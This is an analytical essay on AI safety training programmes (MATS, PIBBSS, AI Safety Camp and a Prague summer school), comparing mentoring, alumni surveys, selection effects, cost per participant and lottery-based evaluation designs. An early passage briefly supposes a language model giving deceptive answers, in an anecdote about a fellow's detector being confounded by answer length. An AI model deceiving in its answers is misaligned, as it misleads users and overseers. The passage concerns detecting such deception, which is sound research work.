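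Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also see a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and overcome obstacles. Over twelve weeks, a fellow may spend only 12 hours with her mentor, less than the 15 hours of talks at the first Prague school. The bigger difference is the 40 hours a week she spends on her own research, or 480 hours in all.

Fellows spend much of that time on attempts that fail. Suppose a fellow builds a detector for deceptive answers from a language model that is right 95% of the time. Her mentor asks whether the deceptive answers in her data are longer than the honest ones. They are, and once she evens out the lengths, the detector does little better than chance. She has lost two weeks, but she will probably check for this unprompted in her next project. A lecturer in Prague could warn her about such flaws in ten minutes, but in the fellowship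 she finds one in her own work, fixes it, and reports to someone who will notice if the fix doesn't hold.

Fellows also have to produce something by a deadline. At MATS they traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. One former fellow complained that the proposal and a five-minute talk took a lot of time away from research. The organisers of PIBBSS, by contrast, thought after their first fellowship in 2022 that good progress had led to too little written work. The next year they asked every fellow for three reports, including a pre-mortem, which describes how the project might fail. In *Retrospective*, their review of the 2023 programme, Nora and Dusan (2024) credit these reports with more and better written results.

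By the end of the fellowship, the mentor has seen the fellow choose a question, get stuck and recover, and can describe this in a reference. MATS also offers a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied.

In four days, participants can have a first conversation about a question and even get an hour of criticism on a draft, as in the mentoring workshops for economists, but they don't have time to try an approach, correct what fails and finish the work. The lecturers therefore can't write a reference based on months of someone's work, and there is no project to extend after the school.

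### Three programmes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places its fellows with established researchers at companies such as Anthropic and non-profits such as Redwood Research. Most fellows work in Berkeley and the rest in London. The summer 2026 programme was its largest up to then. A ten-week autumn programme followed as part of a move to three programmes a year, which MATS announced in its call for applications (MATS, 2026).

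PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, but its fellowship has kept the old name. The fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with mentors from AI safety. The researchers typically have a doctorate or are close to finishing one. Kulveit told Filan that Nora Ammann, TJ Jha and Anna Gajdova founded PIBBSS. Ammann also worked at ACS while she was developing PIBBSS, half-time for part of that period.

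The PIBBSS fellowship had close ties to Prague in its early years. In 2022 its organisers held a retreat near the city and gave a talk at the Human-aligned AI Summer School about the assumptions behind different approaches to alignment. In 2023 the fellows spent six weeks together in a Prague office. The fellowship moved to London in 2024, and its first winter edition began in Cape Town in November 2026. The call for the three-month 2025 fellowship lists Kulveit and Demski among its past mentors.

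AI Safety Camp, which met in Prague in 2018, now runs online and part time. Project leads propose a project and choose their own team. One year of a doctorate or an earlier camp is enough experience to lead a research project, so a lead may be only a little ahead of the team, and the camp is closer to guided teamwork than to an apprenticeship. One of the organisers says that MATS has to arrange everything around the limited time of a few well-known mentors. The camp can run many projects at once because it accepts less experienced leads, some of whom are learning as they go.

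| Programme | Recent size | Length | Research time per person | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 fellows (summer 2026) | 10–12 weeks | 400–480 hours | Established mentor, at least an hour a week |
| PIBBSS | About 20 fellows (from November 2026) | About 3 months | About 500 hours | Mentor from AI safety |
| AI Safety Camp | 27 projects (January–April 2026) | About 15 weeks | About 150 hours | Project lead, weekly team meetings |

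The hours are estimates that assume a 40-hour week for the two full-time programmes and a 10-hour week for the camp. The camp's figures come from Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. Two years earlier, 130 people joined 26 projects, so a team has about five members.

### What former MATS fellows report

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong.

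The response rate implies about 157 alumni. Of those who responded, 78% worked on alignment, but the share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. By December 2026, MATS put the share of its pre-2026 alumni working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security" at 75%. The categories aren't identical, but the later figure makes a share near 36% look unlikely.

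A high share of fellows working in the field doesn't show that the fellowship put them there. MATS also asked about its effect on publications, and 78% of respondents said theirs "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. The report combines the two answers, although someone can say "possibly" about a paper she would almost certainly have written anyway. Only 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8% that it had made one much better.

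Alumni valued their peers at least as highly as their mentors. 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said this of mentorship. The less useful mentors tended to have very little time or little experience of mentoring. A few alumni reported harm. One strained relations with a doctoral supervisor by leaving for an unrelated project, and another came away feeling out of place in the field.

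A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS (2026) reports what those alumni thought had helped them:

| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skills were the most common single answer. MATS concluded that connections and credentials came up more often, but that is true only if several answers are added together. This matters because better skills improve someone's research, while a stronger CV may only change who gets a job.

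The 2025 survey also shows how slowly research gets published. Of 30 respondents whose latest cohort was the seventh, 22 had published something since MATS, compared with 12 of 33 from the eighth, which ran that summer. The employment figures are harder to use. They list all 18 respondents from the eighth cohort's extension as working at a leading AI company and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. MATS advises treating the results as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

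### How much of this is selection?

MATS made offers to about one in 18 applicants for summer 2026. People who can pass that selection have other ways into the field, and some already work in it. In a discussion of AI Safety Camp, a MATS representative wrote that even many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers. MATS therefore aims to speed up researchers' development more than to bring people into the field. Its effect could be large even if every fellow would eventually have worked on alignment anyway, but a survey of where fellows work now can't measure that effect.

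*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (MATS, 2026) compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. This weak prediction shows that MATS has trouble ranking its strongest applicants. Selection could still matter a lot, because mentors rate only the people who got in, and the rejected applicants might have done much worse.

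The ratings are also imprecise. Mentors score each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in these scores. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS suggested standardised mentor evaluations as one way to improve hiring. But if the four scores mostly reflect one judgement, an employer would learn more from a mentor's account of a particular failure and how the fellow dealt with it.

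### Outcomes of PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp

In their retrospective on the 2022 PIBBSS fellowship, the organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They also judged that the programme had made a significant counterfactual difference to 12, largely because many of them had known little or nothing about alignment beforehand. Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Six said the fellowship was a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two said it was equally good.

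The organisers were applying for money to run the programme again, so they had a reason to see it favourably. But they were also frank about its failures, including the shortage of written work and their difficulty in teaching enough machine learning. Their claim of a counterfactual effect is more plausible than it would be for MATS, because a philosopher or biologist who had barely heard of alignment was less likely to enter the field anyway. Still, anyone who applied to a fellowship on AI safety must have had some interest in it already.

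Later fellows were more senior. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 edition describes an assistant professor of mathematics at Toronto who moved into the theory of how neural networks learn, and a biomedical researcher who moved into interpretability. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. The organisers thought the fellows needed more technical help with experiments and more support afterwards.

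Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is the most careful attempt to separate a programme's effect from its participants' existing plans. Arb Research looked up the publications of 101 people who had attended the fourth to sixth camps, all held online. Almost half had published on AI or AI safety, but only 21 had published nothing on either subject before the camp and had since published work unrelated to their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left 8 people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

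The investigators estimated 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The small sample alone is consistent with anything from about 4% to 15%. Some of the eight may already have been heading for the field. But the method misses people who changed career without publishing, and experienced researchers from neighbouring fields whom the camp won over.

They also sent out a survey and got 24 replies, about 10% of the 249 people they counted. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share for whom it was pivotal falls from 17% of respondents to 1.6% of everyone counted.

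The camp's organisers commissioned this assessment and commented on it before publication. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, who later lectured at the 2025 Prague school, is the report's example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Arb disclosed these conflicts and said its investigator worked independently. The result is not flattering enough to suggest that the conflicts influenced it much.

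It is far less flattering than the usual figures. In the same survey, 17 of the 24 respondents, or 71%, worked on AI safety or had a side project in it, close to the 78% in the first MATS survey. On its own, the 71% would make the camp look hugely effective. AI Safety Camp's *Funding case*, an appeal to donors, lists dozens of jobs that alumni later took, and two founders of ACS are on the list. Such lists show that capable people attend the camp, but not whose careers it changed.

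Adding up the totals from different programmes can count the same person more than once. In the discussion of Arb's assessment, one person described leaving a job, spending four months on a camp project while taking an introductory course, and then completing MATS and its extension. The camp, the course and MATS could each fairly count this person as a success.

### Mentoring in theoretical work

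Fellows can discover some mistakes through experiments, without a mentor's help. When the fellow with the detector evened out the lengths of the answers, the detector failed, regardless of what her mentor believed. Experiments won't reveal a theorist's typical mistake, which is a valid proof of something that doesn't matter.

Demski now mentors at MATS. He tells applicants that their fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. Someone with excellent mathematics but no philosophy might struggle to understand which assumptions and theorems are useful. For example, a student can learn the derivation of the free-energy formula in an hour, but judging whether the effort of separate steps really adds up requires a sense of what the theory is for.

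A student acquires this sense, for which nobody has a checklist, through many small criticisms of her own drafts, such as that one definition is too broad or that the argument depends entirely on a certain assumption. The MATS representative similarly argued that producing a researcher in any field often takes an apprenticeship, including "illegible knowledge transfer". If so, theorists should gain more from mentoring than experimentalists, who can learn part of their trade from their results.

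The same process can pass on a mentor's mistakes. One former MATS fellow said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Experiments may expose a false assumption in such a world-model, but a student doing theoretical work may build on it for years. One of Demski's students, for example, might come to see Jeffrey's framework as the obvious place to start before she has read Joyce's reasons for thinking that preferences alone shouldn't determine beliefs. She also has little incentive to challenge her mentor's premises, since he chose her, agreed the topic with her and may write her reference.

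There is no direct comparison of theorists with and without mentors, and the retrospectives contain only hints. A fellow who arrives with training of her own can also teach her mentor. One mentor in the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship reported learning a theorem that the fellow had proved, which connects an agent's not wanting to change how it makes decisions with its sticking to its earlier plans. A handful of fellows that year worked without a mentor, and the organisers thought this went well. But they had allowed it only for people who had already shown they could work independently, so it is little evidence of how a beginner would do.

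Programmes can also limit how much a fellow depends on one person. Demski offers each fellow an hour alone with him every week, plus a two-hour group meeting that may include outside collaborators. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, fellows typically spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers, and some have several mentors. Participants in the Prague school have an advantage here because they hear several lecturers with different starting points within four days, and none of those lecturers decides what they work on next.

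AI Safety Camp carries the opposite risk. A project lead one year into a doctorate is less likely to impose a settled view on the team, but is also less able to tell them when their theorem doesn't matter. The camp has hosted theoretical projects since its first edition, which included a team on bounded rationality that later received a $30,000 grant.

Three months suit some theoretical questions better than others. In 2023 Martín Soto, a PIBBSS fellow, looked for an algorithm for updateless decision theory that would satisfy a list of loosely defined properties. The one he found had many of them but lacked some important ones, and he drew general conclusions about which properties conflict. A year later Magdalena Wache wrote a full formal account of an existing approach to cause and effect at different levels of description, and the organisers were impressed by how quickly her work became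 publishable. Both projects were limited in scope. Soto could report a partial failure as a finding, and Wache started from other people's ideas.

Hierarchical agency is a more open-ended subject. Kulveit told Filan that ACS's projects typically have a bigger scope, or are probably more ambitious, than a fellowship allows. He gave a PIBBSS fellow's paper on using liability law to reduce risks from AI as an example of work that fits a fellowship but that ACS wouldn't take on. He described ACS as an institutional home where most people do research as their job, whereas fellows complete a programme and move on. A theorist who needs a year to find out that her definitions are wrong can more easily spend that year at ACS than in a fellowship that ends with a symposium.

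The difference has narrowed since PIBBSS began hosting full-time research affiliates in January 2024. A MATS fellow who gets the longest extension can also work on one problem for well over a year. But in 2024 MATS described the extension as a period when mentors usually meet fellows less often and fellows concentrate on turning their findings into publications. That helps fellows who already have findings, but a theorist who is still looking for the right question may need her mentor more in the second half of the year than in the first.

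## What does each format cost, and how could its effect be measured?

The Long-Term Future Fund granted $110,000 in 2022 for 150 planned participants, or about $733 each. MATS spends about $40,800 on each additional fellow. Whether a fellowship is worth the extra money depends on how many people each format brings into alignment research who would otherwise have done something else. Nobody has published a good measurement of this for either format.

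### Cost per participant

The grant for the 2022 school came to $733 for each of the 150 planned participants, or $917 each if only 120 came. The full cost per person was probably higher, since other funders may have contributed and participants may have paid fees or their own fares to Prague. The speakers also gave up days of research, and 150 participants would have given up 600 days between them, more than two years of work for one person.

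At $733 per person over four days, the school comes to $183 a day, which is cheap even for a short event. The Long-Term Future Fund also awarded $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan, to which the AI safety company Conjecture planned to invite about 40 researchers. That is about $910 per person per day, though half of the guests were to come from the United States and Britain.

The MATS figure of $40,800 comes from its director, Ryan Kidd, who gave it as the cost of adding one more fellow in an appeal for money to expand the 2026 programmes. It may therefore leave out salaries and rent that MATS would pay anyway, and it includes nothing for the mentors, who volunteer their time. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which leaves $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and everything else.

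A MATS fellow thus costs about 56 times as much as a participant in the school. Most of the difference comes from length, since twelve weeks is 21 times as long as four days. Per day, a fellow costs $486, which is 2.7 times as much as a participant.

The gap is probably growing. For a later cohort, MATS offered $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing. Over three months, a technical fellow who used the whole allowance would cost $67,200 before housing, meals and travel.

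The cost of a PIBBSS fellow is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists three grants from Coefficient Giving, totalling $1,686,290. PIBBSS had 20 fellows in 2022 and planned for about 20 from November 2026. If the 2025 fellowship was the same size and the grants paid for nothing else, each fellow cost about $84,000.

AI Safety Camp is much cheaper because it runs online and part time. Arb Research used a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 people.

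| Programme | Cost per person | Multiple of the school's grant |
|---|---|---|
| The school, 2022 | $733 (grant only) | 1 |
| AI Safety Camp | $600–3,000 | 0.8–4 |
| MATS, 2026 | $40,800 (one more fellow) | 56 |
| PIBBSS, 2025 | About $84,000, if it had 20 fellows | 115 |

### How much more effective must a fellowship be?

If a share p of the school's participants become alignment researchers because of it, each extra researcher costs $733/p, based on the grant of $733 per participant. MATS would need a share 56 times as large to produce extra researchers at the same cost. If the school's full cost was $1,500 per participant, about twice the grant, MATS would need a share 27 times as large.

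| Share of participants the school adds to the field | Cost per extra researcher at $733 a head | Share MATS must reach | Share MATS must reach if the school costs $1,500 a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $367,000 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.5% | $147,000 | 28% | 14% |
| 1% | $73,000 | 56% | 27% |
| 2% | $37,000 | Impossible | 54% |

The school costs $733 per participant. If 1.8% of participants, or about three out of 150, owed their careers to the school, it would cost less per career than MATS, even if every MATS fellow owed their career to the fellowship. But the school's true share could be zero, in which case it wouldn't be cost-effective at any price.

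The camp is a closer comparison because its cost per person is similar to the school's. Arb Research estimated that the camp spent roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. To match that on the 2022 grant, the school would have to turn between 2.4% and 6.1% of its participants, or about four to nine people, into new researchers.

These calculations make fellowships look too expensive because they leave out the value of the research each fellow does during the programme, which takes about 480 hours. If a funder would have paid $20,000 for that research alone, the training costs only the remaining $20,800, and the factor of 56 falls to 28. The calculations also assume that all new researchers are equally valuable. Kidd reports that about 10% of the alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations or teams, and a funder might value one founder more than several junior researchers.

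MATS also aims mainly to speed up people who may enter the field anyway. If it brings every fellow's research career forward by six months, it adds half a year of research for $40,800, or $81,600 per year of research. Arb Research roughly estimates that paying an independent researcher for a year costs $80,000, so on this assumption the fellowship costs about as much per year of research as hiring someone. It is better value than hiring if fellows also become better researchers.

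### If the school sends people on to fellowships

A participant may go from the school to a fellowship and then to a job. Arb Research describes training at different career stages as complementary, meaning that each stage can make the others more valuable. A funder therefore has to consider the cost of the whole route.

Suppose the school leads three of its 150 participants to do a fellowship they wouldn't otherwise have done, and half of such people become researchers as a result. If MATS adds three places for them, the school and the fellowship together cost $232,400 and produce 1.5 extra researchers, at about $155,000 each. If the school leads 15 participants to do the fellowship instead of three, the cost per extra researcher falls to about $96,000, because the school's cost is spread over more researchers.

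MATS may not add places, however. It already turns away most of its applicants, so a participant from Prague who gets in probably displaces somebody else. If the fellowship has a 50% chance of turning the Prague participant into an extra researcher, and would have had a 40% chance with the person displaced, three such replacements add only 0.3 researchers. MATS would have filled the places anyway, so only the school's $110,000 counts as a cost, which comes to $367,000 per extra researcher. With 15 replacements, the cost falls to $73,000 per extra researcher.

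That second calculation depends on whether fellowships are short of good applicants, not on the factor of 56. General research programmes probably aren't short of them. Weronika Żurek estimates in a review that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and finds that senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers are in shorter supply. The school may be more useful to programmes looking for unusual people, such as biologists for PIBBSS or, for Demski, philosophers who can do mathematics.

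### Why funders pay for short events

The Long-Term Future Fund gave no public reasons for its grant to the school, but its managers explained some similar decisions in the same report. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, recommended a retreat for the winners of an alignment contest. She argued that retreats had a strong record of getting people more involved, especially when participants met professionals. Another manager supported a small research retreat on decision theory, saying that such events are productive and cheap because the only expenses are travel and housing.

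These reasons apply only partly to the school. The contest winners had already shown unusual ability, and they were to spend their retreat discussing their own work. The school's participants also meet professionals, but in a larger group and mostly as an audience.

Caleb Parikh, who assessed the Japanese workshop, pointed out that an organisation with other money can ask a funder to pay for its most attractive project, then spend what it saves on something the funder likes less. Partly for this reason, he cut his estimate of the workshop grant's cost-effectiveness by about three-quarters. If the Prague organisers could have paid for the 2022 school from another source, the school didn't depend on the $110,000.

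The fund also became stricter after awarding the grant. Its managers estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would not have met the standard they adopted at the end of that year. They didn't name those grants.

Asya Bergal, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, makes a more general argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety may add a whole career's work to the field. She adds that events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, whereas most books and videos reach few people. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Her argument explains why even a small p could justify a school, but p itself has to be estimated from evidence.

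Funders may also value some converts more than others. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains that the donor gave the project its $25,000 minimum partly because large funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. A funder who shares those large funders' preference would value a school that produces theorists less than one that produces the same number of engineers.

### What evaluators have done so far

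In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined what 17 training programmes had published about their results. The programmes included MATS, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp, but not the Prague school. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

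Kidd replied in the comments that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. ML4Good, which runs short training courses in AI safety, responded to the audit by releasing an assessment it had used in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

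The closest work on short events that Thomas-Walters found is Fodor and Tidmarsh's 2024 study of EAGx conferences, which compared how attendees and non-attendees changed over time. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, but people who sign up for a conference may already be about to change direction. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* instead models several programmes, including a 10-day one for high school students. A model can show which assumptions matter most, but those assumptions still need to be measured.

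### A lottery for borderline applicants

The school's organisers could measure its effect by choosing some participants at random. They would accept the strongest applicants and reject the unsuitable ones as usual, then draw lots among those in between. Two years later, they would compare the share doing alignment research among those admitted by lot with the share among those rejected by lot. As with the mentoring workshop for economists, only chance would have determined who was in each group, so a selection effect couldn't explain a consistent difference.

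The organisers can use a lottery even with rolling admission, by drawing lots for each borderline applicant as the application arrives. They should publish their definition of alignment research beforehand and have somebody who doesn't know the results of the draw classify each person's career. Much of the evidence is already public, in job profiles and publications, so the study wouldn't depend on applicants who lost the draw answering a survey. Applicants should agree to this use of their data when they apply.

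Kidd opposes a lottery at MATS, mainly because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. This objection hardly applies to the school, since lecturers speak to the whole room and don't choose their audience. Kidd also thinks AI is advancing too fast to risk a weaker cohort or wait 6 to 18 months for results. Other commenters thought it unfair to turn away a top applicant by chance. Limiting the lottery to borderline applicants avoids that, and their admission would otherwise depend on small differences in a noisy assessment.

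The sample size is a much bigger problem. Suppose 10% of the losers and 20% of the winners end up in alignment research. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if the school has no effect, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The comparison would need about 200 winners, more than the whole school planned for in 2022, and the strongest applicants would take many of the places. If a fifth of the winners didn't come, the difference would shrink to 8 points and each group would need about 290 people.

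Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 10% to 11%, would take about 14,700 people in each group. Yet that rise, one extra researcher per hundred participants, would be enough to make the school worth its price on the figures above. If a study with 200 people per group found 10% in both, the true effect could plausibly be up to about six percentage points in either direction. That result could rule out a very large effect, but it wouldn't prove that the school wasn't worth its price.

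### Ways to need fewer people

The organisers could pool results from several editions. With 30 winners and 30 losers a year, they would reach 200 in each group after seven editions. They would have to compare winners with losers from the same year, because the job market for alignment researchers changes quickly. The result would also be an average over different programmes, and a school about language models may not have the same effect as one about decision theory. Adding results from other short courses would be faster, but the programmes would vary even more.

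Thomas-Walters recommends comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, which requires no lottery and can use old applications. If career outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with score, a sudden jump at the cut-off is the programme's effect. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale and later reassessed them. His average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37, and he had initially rated one of the two strongest performers below average. Two applicants a fraction of a point apart are therefore probably similar.

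For the school, this would work only if the organisers scored applicants consistently and had a real cut-off. They still had places in late June 2025, according to *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025*, so they may have rejected only people they considered unsuitable. Few applicants are close to a cut-off in any one year, so pooling is even more necessary.

Both designs measure the effect on borderline applicants. A commenter from ML4Good said the organisation runs its courses mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, because it expects those three to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Another commenter also worried that one or two people might account for much of a programme's impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without the programme. Her reply is plausible for people already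 set on alignment, but less so for a brilliant physicist who has never considered it.

Turning suitable people away would be wasteful if the school had spare places, but the organisers could hold a lottery for financial support instead. In 2025 they had extra money to support some participants, and in a similar year they could offer it at random to applicants who say they can't otherwise afford to come. Applicants who didn't get the offer could still attend. If the offer raised attendance by 50 percentage points, the difference in outcomes between the groups would be only half the school's effect, and a study of careers would need about 680 people in each group.

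Measuring the effect on a nearer-term outcome takes fewer people because the school can change it more easily. If attending raised the share who apply for a mentored fellowship within a year from 20% to 40%, a study would need about 80 people in each group, which three editions with 30 winners each would provide. But applying is only an early step towards a career, and at MATS's acceptance rate of about one in 18, 20 extra applications would lead to roughly one extra offer.

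Even a study with a perfect lottery can exaggerate the gain to the field. If a winner takes a fellowship place that would have gone to a loser, the study counts one success and one failure, although the number of fellows hasn't changed. To detect this, evaluators would have to ask fellowships and employers whom they would have chosen instead. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers when they hire someone, while they still remember the other finalists.

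The organisers might find it easier to fund a randomised study of the school than another ordinary edition. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* supports new projects at existing organisations, typically with grants of $10,000 to $150,000. A study like this would be the first of a summer school in AI safety, and following a few hundred people through public records should cost much less than running the school.
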